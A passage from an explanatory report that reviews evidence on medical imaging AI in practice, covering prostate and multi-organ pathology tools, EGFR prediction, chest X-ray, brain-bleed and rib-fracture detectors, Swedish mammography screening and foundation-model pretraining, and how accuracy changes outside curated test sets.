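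*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 biopsy cases at NHS teaching hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, 1,049 of them with an AI tool that had not been tuned to those hospitals. The hospitals took consecutive cases as far as the work allowed, including repeat biopsies, patients on hormone treatment and slides with artifacts. They excluded 47 cases (2.8%), mostly for duplicate records or technical faults.

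The hospitals introduced the tool in stages. Pathologists first worked without it to provide a baseline. At two hospitals, they then diagnosed 386 cases, locking in each diagnosis before looking at the output. If the output differed from their diagnosis on whether there was cancer, and for most differences in grade, they ordered a stain or asked a colleague before signing the report. In the final stage, which covered 604 cases at all three hospitals, they could look at the output at any time.

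Seeing the tool's output led pathologists to change 21 of the 386 diagnoses (5.4%), and five of the changes (1.3% of all diagnoses) could have affected treatment. One diagnosis changed from benign to a small low-grade cancer, and another from benign to atypical small acinar proliferation, an uncertain category. The other 19 changes were to the cancer's grade, on a scale from 1 to 5. The final grade matched the tool's in only nine of the 19, so prompting a second look accounted for much of the benefit.

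Second reviews take time, and they help even without AI. Under the study's rules, 142 of the 386 cases (37%) went for review. The study had no comparison group in which colleagues reviewed as many cases without the tool, so we can't tell how many of the 21 changes a second opinion alone would have produced.

The new cancer diagnosis is also weaker evidence than it seems. The pathologist had seen the suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing the tool would come next, the pathologist locked in "benign" and waited. The tool flagged the spot, the pathologist ordered the stain, and the study counted the result as a diagnosis changed by AI. Without the tool, the pathologist would probably still have ordered the stain.

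The effect on the work is clearer. The paper doesn't identify the hospitals, so the table uses its letters.

| Hospital | Cases with extra stains, before AI | Cases with extra stains, with AI | Change in average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | 30 hours shorter |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | 6 hours longer (not significant) |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | 29 hours shorter (not significant) |

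Staining fell substantially at every hospital, even after the researchers adjusted for the mix of diagnoses. At Hospital B, a second pathologist reports every case in time for a treatment meeting, which probably determines how quickly cases are reported there, with or without the software. The periods with and without AI were months apart, so other changes may have contributed to the results. Fewer stains are an improvement only if no cancers are missed, and the study didn't follow patients to check. The mix of diagnoses didn't change significantly, which is somewhat reassuring.

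Browning and colleagues also compared the tool's own results with the final diagnoses. It flagged at least 95% of the cases with cancer or suspicious glands at every hospital in both stages. It missed 17 cases in all, and 15 of them were atypical small acinar proliferation, a category Paige didn't train it to classify separately.

At hospitals A and B, the tool's specificity was 66% (43 of 65 benign cases) when pathologists had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing its output, and 87% (88 of 101) when they could see the output from the start. Browning and colleagues suspect that the small number of benign cases explains the gap, but chance alone is unlikely to produce one this large. Pathologists may also have agreed with the tool more often when they saw its output early. Because the tool was scored against the final diagnosis, any error that a pathologist accepted would count as a correct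 answer. However, the share of benign diagnoses didn't fall, which suggests that pathologists weren't simply accepting the tool's false alarms.

The absence of a flag could also sway a pathologist. All eight pathologists who answered the final survey were confident that a case without flags would usually turn out benign, and they ranked this reassurance as the tool's most useful output. Yet of the 54 cases without flags that pathologists had diagnosed before seeing the tool's output, 11 (20%) had a final diagnosis of cancer or suspicious glands. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue.

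Oxford University Hospitals concludes in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) that NHS laboratories can use AI safely. The evidence supports this for urology specialists who still read every slide. The study didn't include non-specialist pathologists, who read most British prostate biopsies. They may gain more from the tool, as earlier studies suggest, but may also be less able to tell when it is wrong.

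### Fewer stains and three missed high-grade cancers

The drop in staining raises the question of whether a model could safely advise pathologists when to skip a stain. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, tested this with a different prostate model, from the project with the inked Swedish slides described earlier. They trained it with slide-level labels, drawing on a collection of 58,744 slides from 15 sites in 11 countries.

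Unlike the usual curated dataset, the test consisted entirely of difficult cases: 510 slides from laboratories in Norway, France and Switzerland for which the original pathologist had ordered a stain. The Norwegian laboratory had also supplied training slides, but from other patients. The pathologists had finished the cases long before the test, so the model's output did not influence them. The table adds up the results from the three laboratories, on the assumption that pathologists would stain only the slides the model flagged.

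| Flag a slide if its cancer probability exceeds | Cancers missed (of 250) | Benign slides cleared (of 260) | Stains avoided (of 510) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 237 | 259 |
| 20% | 12 | 229 | 241 |
| 1% | 0 | 185 | 185 |

At the 50% cutoff, three of the 22 misses were high-grade cancers, all from the Norwegian laboratory and two from the same patient. The tissue was crushed and folded, which hid part of the growth pattern. Two pathologists who reviewed the routine slides without knowing the model's answers each identified all three as high-grade cancer, so Blilie and colleagues think a pathologist would be very unlikely to miss them in practice. They also point out that a pathologist who strongly suspects cancer would order a stain whatever the model advised.

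That is a reasonable expectation, but the review didn't test it under the conditions the tool would create. One of the two reviewers was an experienced prostate specialist, and neither had software labeling the slide as probably benign. The Articulate Pro case shows that just expecting an answer from the tool can change what a pathologist does.

Most of the other misses were minor. Eighteen slides had at most a tiny area of low-grade cancer, and the reviewers would not have called most of these slides cancer even with the stain. The remaining miss was probably ductal adenocarcinoma, which makes up about 0.17% of prostate cancers. The team had not specifically trained the model to detect it.

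At the 1% cutoff, the model caught all 250 cancers, including the three high-grade ones. The researchers compared the cutoffs on these same slides, so a laboratory would have to confirm the 1% setting on new cases. A model that misses about 1 in 80 cancers could still catch all 250 in a study of this size. The model would have avoided 44% of the stains in Norway and 42% in France, but only 21% in Switzerland, partly because more of the Swiss slides had cancer.

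### One detector for many organs

Prostate biopsies are fairly uniform specimens, but Paige Pan Cancer has to flag invasive cancer in biopsies from 16 kinds of tissue. Paige built it on Virchow, a foundation model. *Using artificial intelligence to prioritize pathology samples* (Rienda, Vale and colleagues, 2024) tested a beta version on 62 past cases from a laboratory in Porto, half of them biopsies and half resections (surgically removed organs or parts of organs). The study sampled cases at random within each half but used one slide chosen as representative of each case, so it did not test the search through a patient's other slides.

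Sensitivity was 93.3% in biopsies and 94.7% in resections, and specificity was 87.5% in biopsies and 75.0% in resections. With so few cases, the comparison means little. The 75.0% is nine correct out of 12 cancer-free resections, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The paper reports 56 of 62 cases correct overall, but its error table lists seven errors, which would leave 55 correct.

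All seven errors were either outside the tool's intended use or involved growths that weren't invasive. Four were in resections, which the tool isn't meant for. Two of these were false alarms on tissue that the fixative had not preserved properly, and the other two were in the thyroid, which isn't one of the 16 tissues the tool covers. Another false alarm came from swollen but harmless tissue at the back of the nose, which isn't covered either. The last two errors were on bladder growths, one benign and one malignant, that had not invaded the surrounding tissue.

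In one case, the tool flagged a prostate that the laboratory had reported as free of cancer after radiotherapy, and further stains revealed a cancer of about 1 mm. The researchers counted the answer as correct, but the tool may have been right by luck, because its crosshair was on benign glands elsewhere on the slide.

### A stomach system designed for routine work

Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more of the range of cases in advance when they built a Japanese system for stomach biopsies, described in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*. They trained it on 1,925 samples from six hospitals. Besides the usual cancers, which grow from the stomach lining, they included two kinds of lymphoma and gastrointestinal stromal tumors, which grow from the stomach wall. Three pathologists outlined the malignant areas by hand. A second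 network looks for signet ring cells, cancer cells that can be scattered singly and are easy to miss.

The test covered a narrower range of cases than the training data. It used 190 samples from a seventh hospital, 92 clearly benign and 98 definitely malignant. The only malignant samples from outside the stomach lining were five lymphomas of one type, with no stromal tumors and no lymphomas of the other type. The team had also set the system's cutoffs using other samples from that hospital.

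When the team's most experienced pathologist viewed the system's output at low magnification, the most sensitive setting marked 98.0% of the malignant samples and left 78.3% of the benign ones unmarked. At the strictest setting, the figures were 87.8% and 100%, so every marked sample was malignant, but the system missed 12 of the 98 cancers. The paper wrongly interprets the 100% to mean that a sample without marks contains no cancer.

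Five pathologists then read these samples and nine others, including some uncertain ones, first without the system and immediately afterwards with it. Their average sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0% and their specificity fell from 94.7% to 94.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. Across all five readers, that is about five more cancers found in 500 readings and two more false alarms in 495. The team has begun a larger study with eight pathologists and more than 700 samples. Routine use remains the developers' aim until a laboratory uses the system on live cases.

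### A silent trial in lung cancer

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial of the model EAGLE at Memorial Sloan Kettering. EAGLE predicts from a routine slide whether a lung adenocarcinoma has a mutation in the gene *EGFR*, which determines the first treatment. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks. The hospital's rapid test takes about two days, but it uses up scarce tissue and misses some mutations.

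The team trained EAGLE by adapting a foundation model with 5,174 of the hospital's slides, taken from routine work and labeled with the sequencing results. Over four months in 2024, EAGLE scored 197 new lung tumor samples, typically within 44 minutes, and reached an AUC of 0.890. It had reached 0.896 on an earlier batch, so its performance held up nearly unchanged on slides made after the team finished the model.

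The trial left out the other 118 samples the team had processed, which came from places the cancer had spread to. On such samples in the earlier batch, the AUC was only 0.760. Restricting the tool to samples it handles well is sensible, but more than a third of patients then get no benefit from it. The AUC also varied between hospitals, from 0.870 on slides from another New York hospital group to 0.808 in Munich and 0.772 in Gothenburg, although the last two sets had fewer than 100 slides each.

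An AUC of 0.89 is too low to replace a genetic test, so the team proposed using only the extreme scores. A very low score would count as negative and a very high one as positive, while samples in between would still get the rapid test, a form of abstention. With cutoffs set on the earlier batch, this would have avoided 18% to 43% of rapid tests. At the 43% setting, 96.3% of the negative results and 98.4% of the positive ones would have been correct, close to the rapid test's 95.4% and 98.8%. This reduction is simulated, because nobody acted on the scores. Sequencing would still have to confirm positive results before treatment.

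Many of EAGLE's false positives were tumors with mutations in related genes. Cases it scored too low included samples of loose cells, samples that were mostly blood, and tumors with an unusual appearance. In the same paper, excluding the Cancer Genome Atlas slides with the most severe artifacts raised the AUC from 0.860 to 0.918 without any change to the model.

### Which tools held up, and what we don't see

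The tools mostly made the kinds of errors that had been predicted. They raised false alarms on atrophy, missed cancers that were rare variants or in damaged tissue, and performed worse on specimens that developers had not trained for. But the failures were much smaller than that of the CAMELYON16 model in New York. Paige Prostate found nearly all the cancers at five hospitals in three countries, and its main weakness was false alarms. The prostate model in the staining study still performed well on difficult slides once its developers lowered the cutoff. EAGLE still performed well on tumors in the lung at the hospital that trained it.

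Developers trained all three tools on thousands of slides from routine work, with one label for each whole slide and no outlined regions. Each tool answers a narrow question about a type of specimen that usually suits that question, so a short label set is less of a problem. Paige Pan Cancer and the stomach system look promising, but 62 cases and a test without borderline samples are too little evidence to say that either works reliably in routine use.

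This pattern fits the argument against small, preselected datasets but doesn't prove it. None of these studies put a tool trained on a small set of hand-picked regions into live use, so they don't show whether such a tool would do worse in practice. The stomach system was trained on outlined regions and still did well in its limited test, perhaps because the outlines covered varied tissue from six hospitals.

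Five hospitals is also a small, nonrandom sample for judging Paige Prostate. The three in England were academic centers that already diagnosed prostate biopsies on screen.

Paige had a role in most of this evidence. It helped design Articulate Pro and write the paper, but it took no part in the analysis, and public money paid for the study. ISRCTN, a public registry of studies, lists a Paige employee as one of the study's three contacts. Tempus, a diagnostics company, now has the prostate software among its products and has promoted the results, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Tempus Highlights AI's Role in Improving Prostate Biopsy Reporting Accuracy*. Companies have more reason to support a trial at a well-equipped hospital than at one where the tool might struggle, though their involvement doesn't make the results wrong.

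Failures are also less likely to be published. A hospital that tries a tool for two months and switches it off has little reason to write a paper, and the tool's maker has even less. Nobody knows how often this happens. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* notes that studies following new cases at several centers are still scarce, so even a few unpublished failures could change conclusions about how well these tools work. Registering trials before they start and publishing all results would make such failures visible.

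## What has radiology's longer experience with deployed tools shown?

In most hospitals, X-rays, CT scans and other radiology images are digital from the start. Companies could therefore sell AI tools to radiology departments without waiting for anyone to scan glass slides, and researchers have had more chances to test those tools on ordinary patients. Radiology tools also usually receive the whole image, so their failures show how much can go wrong even when nobody has selected a region in advance.

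### The early warnings, 2018 to 2020

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as an outside test. The three sources supplied 158,323 X-rays. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

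A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai films together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. It did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals that supplied its training films. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined films.

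To test this explanation, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / at NIH | AUC, new films from the same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
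| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted whether a film showed pneumonia, the better the network did on films from the hospitals that supplied its training data. It did worse on films from Indiana after training on any of the unbalanced sets, but only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. It also separated Mount Sinai's ward films from its emergency films without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A model built for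 one hospital can therefore still learn which department a patient came from.

The second warning concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, took an existing network trained on the NIH films and had a radiologist look through its mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. When the radiologist labeled the test films for drains, the AUC turned out to be 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The paper gives 0.87 overall. (The numbers don't quite fit together, since 80% of the cases had drains and a weighted average would be 0.91, but the gap between the groups is large either way.)

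An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed it. *Hidden Stratification* also describes a failure that involved no shortcut. A hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up only 38 of 643 cases, so they barely affected the average.

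The drain problem affected more than one network. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that, across datasets, models gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to chest X-rays with a visible drain, even when the patient's lung had not collapsed.

### How often accuracy falls on outside data

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected 83 published studies that had tested 86 algorithms on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of the algorithms (81%). Chance alone would have produced a fall for about half of them even if they worked equally well on outside data, so the larger changes are more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 21 of those. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, fewer than 5% (about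 four algorithms) improved by 0.05 or more.

By this standard, the CAMELYON16 model's 20-point drop in New York is among the worst quarter of radiology results, and its one-point drop in Boston is unremarkable. Yu and colleagues found no study feature that predicted how much an algorithm's performance would drop, so readers can't tell from the paper which models will perform well on outside data. Only three of the studies collected any data prospectively, so the review mostly compares performance on one set of archived images with performance on another.

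### Four chest X-ray products in Denmark

Commercial products should do better than research models, because their makers have more data and have to satisfy regulators. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Louis Plesner and colleagues tested four such products on X-rays of 2,040 consecutive adult patients at four Danish hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* names the makers as Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers.

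The team looked for airspace disease (cloudy lung, for example from pneumonia), pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Each range below runs from the worst product to the best.

| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity, films with no finding or one | Specificity, films with four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
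| Pleural effusion | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

The last two columns cover the same products, hospitals and cutoffs, and differ mainly in how much else was wrong with the patient. A developer who tested only normal films and films with a single disease would have reported results like those in the middle column and missed those in the last. In Denmark, 421 of the 1,647 films without airspace disease (26%) showed at least four other findings.

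The tools were also weaker on small or vague findings. They caught 81–100% of larger findings but only 33–61% of vague patches of airspace disease. For small pneumothoraxes and effusions, sensitivity ranged from 9% to 94%, depending on the product and the finding.

Overall, the tools missed about as many findings as the hospitals' radiologists but produced more false positives. Their reports of airspace disease were correct 40–50% of the time. Their reports of pneumothorax were correct 56–86% of the time, compared with 96% for the radiologists. All four tools mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax in one patient and old scarring for airspace disease in another.

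The comparison was a little unfair because the radiologists had the patient's history, earlier images and sometimes a side view, and the tools had none of these. The patients were also old and ill, with a median age of 72, and regulators had cleared the tools to assist a radiologist, not to replace one. But elderly patients with several diseases are common in hospitals, and curation leaves patient history out of pathology datasets too.

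### One brain-bleed detector in several hospitals

Several companies sell software that flags bleeding inside the skull on CT scans so that a radiologist reads these emergency cases first. Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, ran one such product, made by Aidoc, on 3,605 consecutive emergency head scans at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The software detected 92.3% of the bleeds, but 18.7% of its alarms were false, a higher share than the team had expected from earlier studies.

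The software did worse in patients who had already had brain surgery, and its accuracy also varied with the type and number of bleeds. Ridley reports in *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* that accuracy varied with age as well. The software raised 74 false alarms and missed 27 bleeds, while the neuroradiologist who had read the scans raised four and missed six. About three-quarters of the software's false alarms came from harmless dense spots, which look bright on CT, like fresh blood. The team then measured image quality and texture but found nothing that explained the errors. A scan that the software and the neuroradiologist both got wrong would have counted as correct, so the true miss rates are probably a little higher for both.

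Two hospitals published tests of Aidoc's software in 2026.

| Hospital | Scans | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison | 3,605 | 9.7% | 92.3% | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Geneva | 2,153 | 15.4% | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |
| Stockholm | 3,902 | 4.5% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |

In the Geneva test, a silent trial, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran the software on consecutive emergency scans and hid the results from the radiologists (*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*). Residents, who are doctors still in training, found 96.4% of the bleeds in their first reports. The software found 95.2% when the patient was bleeding in several places but only 69.2% when there was a single site. It missed mostly small bleeds, bleeds against the membranes that divide the brain,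 and older bleeds, which look less bright. Both were scored against the supervising radiologist's final report, which started from the resident's report, so the residents' score is probably too high. The software caught six of the 12 bleeds the residents missed.

Pedrini and colleagues also list four other published tests of the same product, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 87.2%. The October 2026 meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies of many algorithms and found a sensitivity of 94.5%. All seven hospital results for this product are lower.

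Some products perform much worse than others. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on the same Stockholm scans. Aidoc's found 90.3% of the bleeds, and the other two found 61.4% and 63.6%. All three were cleared for sale in Europe and the United States. The makers of the two weaker ones asked to stay anonymous, so hospitals can't tell from the paper which products to avoid.

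The Stockholm figures are also somewhat generous. Järlevi and colleagues excluded patients with tumors, which can set off false alarms. They didn't recheck scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called negative, so any bleed that all of them missed was not counted. But at least one program caught eight bleeds that both hospital radiologists had missed. The team calculated that Aidoc's software and the first reader together would find 96.0% of bleeds, assuming the reader correctly dismissed every false alarm.

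Dismissing false alarms takes time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a hospital where radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer on scans that AI software had wrongly flagged.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study of three hemorrhage detectors at several centers, reports accuracy within the usual published range, even though the scans included artifacts and the after-effects of surgery. But one of the three detectors produced many more false alarms than the others.

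### From 262 chosen films to 23,251 ordinary ones

The closest radiology parallel to the curated pathology datasets comes from a rib fracture detector built at MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taipei. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, trained it on films from 2010 to 2020, about half of which showed a fracture. Of the 262 films in the test set, 257 showed fractures. In April 2023 the team connected the detector to the emergency department and let it run silently for three months.

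| | Chosen test set | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Films or examinations | 262 | 23,251 |
| Share with a fracture | 98% | about 3% |
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 96.6% | 24.2% |

The bottom row is the most dramatic, but it mostly reflects how rare fractures are. With the emergency department's specificity of 93.3%, even a sensitivity of 89.5% would have left only about 28% of the alarms correct. The test set could never have revealed this, because it contained just five films without a fracture. (The paper counts eight false alarms on that set, which is more than five, so the 96.6% is unclear in any case.)

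The 15-point drop in sensitivity is the real deterioration, because sensitivity doesn't depend on how common fractures are. The emergency films probably included more faint fractures than the preselected films. The reference standard also changed, from an emergency physician's outlines to the radiologists' reports. X-ray reports miss many rib fractures, and CT scans confirmed some of the detector's supposed false alarms, so the detector may have performed somewhat better than measured. It also stopped working for 14 days when a graphics processor failed, a kind of fault that tests on stored images can't reveal.

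### An accurate flag that changed nothing

A tool can flag disease without helping the patient. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software that moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue speeds up the diagnosis of lung cancer. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts in England. The software analyzed all of them but reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days.

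On those days, the median time to a radiology report was 34 hours instead of 47. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days instead of 46, a difference well within chance. The hospitals seem to have been short of CT appointments and staff, which faster reports don't provide.

The software and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Reviewers checked 26,505 of these and found something that needed action on 4,994 (18.8%). The abstract's figure of 23.9% appears to count the 1,756 unreviewed X-rays as needing action. Among the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist called normal and the software called abnormal, and their diagnosis took a median of 106 days. In 22 others, only the radiologist found an abnormality. The software could therefore help to find some cancers earlier, but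 radiologists would have to pick them out from thousands of disagreements that need no action.

More trials are under way. Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, set out the plan for a randomized trial of fracture software across several centers. One of the researchers works for a Danish company that makes such software. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, used CT to check chest X-ray readings in 920 emergency patients. A commercial system and an emergency physician made partly different mistakes, so combining their readings caught more disease but also raised more false alarms. The evidence at the end of 2026 supports using X-ray and brain CT tools as a second reader at hospitals that have measured the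 tools' performance locally, but not leaving them to work alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The clearest success is in breast screening. In Sweden's program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to a system in which AI sorted the mammograms by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software also gave them decision support.

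*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

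| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly met that aim, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as a reduction, but it could easily be due to chance.

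The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its benefit to patients is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within about two years. Some will be dangerous tumors found early, and some may be tumors that would never have harmed the woman. Most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the cancer prevention paper describes as a sign of real benefit, though longer follow-up is needed to measure it. Even on the most cautious interpretation, the program cut its reading work by almost half with no measurable loss to patients, and no pathology tool has evidence this strong.

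Screening suits a narrow tool unusually well. The software only has to judge whether a mammogram looks suspicious enough for a closer look. Technicians take the same few views of every breast. The program invites women by age, not because they are ill, so the mix of patients barely changes from month to month, and few of them resemble the Danish patients with four findings on one film. Most mammograms are normal, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the radiologists' job as repetitive, with hundreds of mammograms to read each week. The makers could collect training data that closely matched this work. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the system was trained, validated and tested on more than 200,000 images.

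How the program used the software mattered as much. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a woman wrongly rated "low risk" lost only the second reading. Because interval cancers are eventually diagnosed, the researchers could count the misses without relying on another radiologist's opinion of the same image.

### What carries over to pathology

The radiology tools here searched the whole image themselves but still failed in most of the familiar ways. They missed small findings, raised false alarms on patients with several diseases, and lost accuracy at other hospitals. Training pathology models on whole slides is therefore worth doing but can't be enough, because the choice of cases and labels lowers performance on its own.

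Signs of medical treatment cause errors in both specialties. Chest drains and old brain surgery caused errors in the radiology software, much as scars from earlier armpit surgery did in the lymph node model in Linköping. Hospital patients show the effects of past treatment as well as disease, which developers tend to overlook when they think of a dataset as a collection of diseases.

Pathology tools, like radiology tools, also need local testing. Aidoc's sensitivity ranged from 68% to 92% across seven published tests, and nobody could have predicted a given hospital's figure from the others. Testing is much cheaper in radiology. The Taipei team processed 23,251 examinations in three months because the images were already on the hospital's computers, while most pathology laboratories would first have to buy scanners.

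Chest X-ray models can process a whole image at once, but pathology slides are too large for that. Zech and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 224 pixels a side before giving it to the network. They note that this loses detail, but pneumonia usually remains visible. If a developer did the same to a slide 100,000 pixels wide, each remaining pixel would cover about 0.11 mm, and a cluster of tumor cells 0.2 mm across would be about two pixels wide. Pathology models therefore have to work tile by tile, which causes extra false alarms. The brain-bleed software's specificity of 94–99%, by contrast, already applies to a complete scan.

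Tissue processing adds variation that radiology doesn't have. X-ray machines and their settings differ, as the hospital-recognition results show, but radiology doesn't require cutting or staining tissue. Repeat testing is easier in pathology, however, because the laboratory keeps the slide and the block. Researchers can rescan the same slide, as Campanella and colleagues did, or stain a fresh section. Radiologists can seldom repeat a scan just to test software, because the patient has changed by then and would receive another dose of radiation.

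The largest difference between these radiology tools and pathology is the number of possible answers. A brain-bleed detector has two, and the chest X-ray tools in Denmark were tested on three findings, while a pathologist reading a skin biopsy chooses among hundreds of diagnoses. Some pathology work does come close to screening. Cervical smears, sentinel nodes and prostate biopsies each pose one main question about a fairly standard specimen, and the answer is often no. These are the most likely places for a result like MASAI's.

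A mistake does more harm in pathology than in radiology. A woman with a suspicious mammogram goes on to further tests, which usually expose a false alarm. If those tests include a biopsy, a pathologist decides whether she has cancer. The surgeon and the oncologist act on the pathologist's report, and often no later test would show that it was wrong.

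## Do foundation models and general AI models remove the problem?

Many of the failures described so far came from models trained for one task on a few hundred or a few thousand labeled slides. Two newer kinds of model are trained differently. A pathology foundation model learns from hundreds of thousands of slides, sometimes millions, without diagnoses attached. A general multimodal model, such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, accepts images along with text and can answer questions about a slide without being trained for that task.

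### What pretraining changes

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PathOrchestra*, describe a typical foundation model. They pretrained it on 300,000 slides of 20 kinds of tissue, from three centers and four makers of scanner. For each tile, the training program makes several altered crops, some covering much of the tile and some only a small part, with changes to color and sharpness. Two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher, produce a description of each crop. The program adjusts the student until its description of a small crop matches the teacher's description of a large one. (The teacher is a slow running average of the student's earlier versions, which keeps the target steady.)

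A description in this step is a set of probabilities over a long list of categories that have no names and take shape during training. If the teacher's probabilities are p_t and the student's are p_s, the program minimizes

−Σ p_t × log(p_s)

If the teacher assigns 90% and 10% to two categories, a student that assigns the same percentages scores 0.33, while one that assigns 50% to each scores 0.69. To score low on millions of tiles, the student has to learn how tissue is organized, such as what usually surrounds a certain kind of gland.

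Foundation models can be pretrained without anyone outlining lesions or agreeing on diagnoses, so the training slides can include inflamed glands, unusual tumors and smudged sections. But the pretrained model only turns each image tile into a list of numbers. Developers still have to train a classifier, usually an attention model, on those numbers, which requires slides with known answers.

Choosing slides to train a classifier on top of a foundation model brings curation back. *Benchmarking Embedding Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (Chen, Campanella and colleagues, 2024) used slides from two New York health systems to provide a test closer to practice than public collections allow. For breast cancer detection, the 999 positive slides came from tissue blocks that had received the standard panel of cancer markers. The 999 negative slides came from cases with no such panel,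 no mastectomy, and no mention of cancer or carcinoma in the report. This rule would exclude a case whose report said "carcinoma cannot be excluded". It also excludes mastectomies from the negative group but not the positive one, so the classifier could have used specimen type as a clue. This is a sensible way to gather about 2,000 slides without rereading them all, but it shows the classifier few doubtful cases, however many the foundation model saw.

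### The case for foundation models

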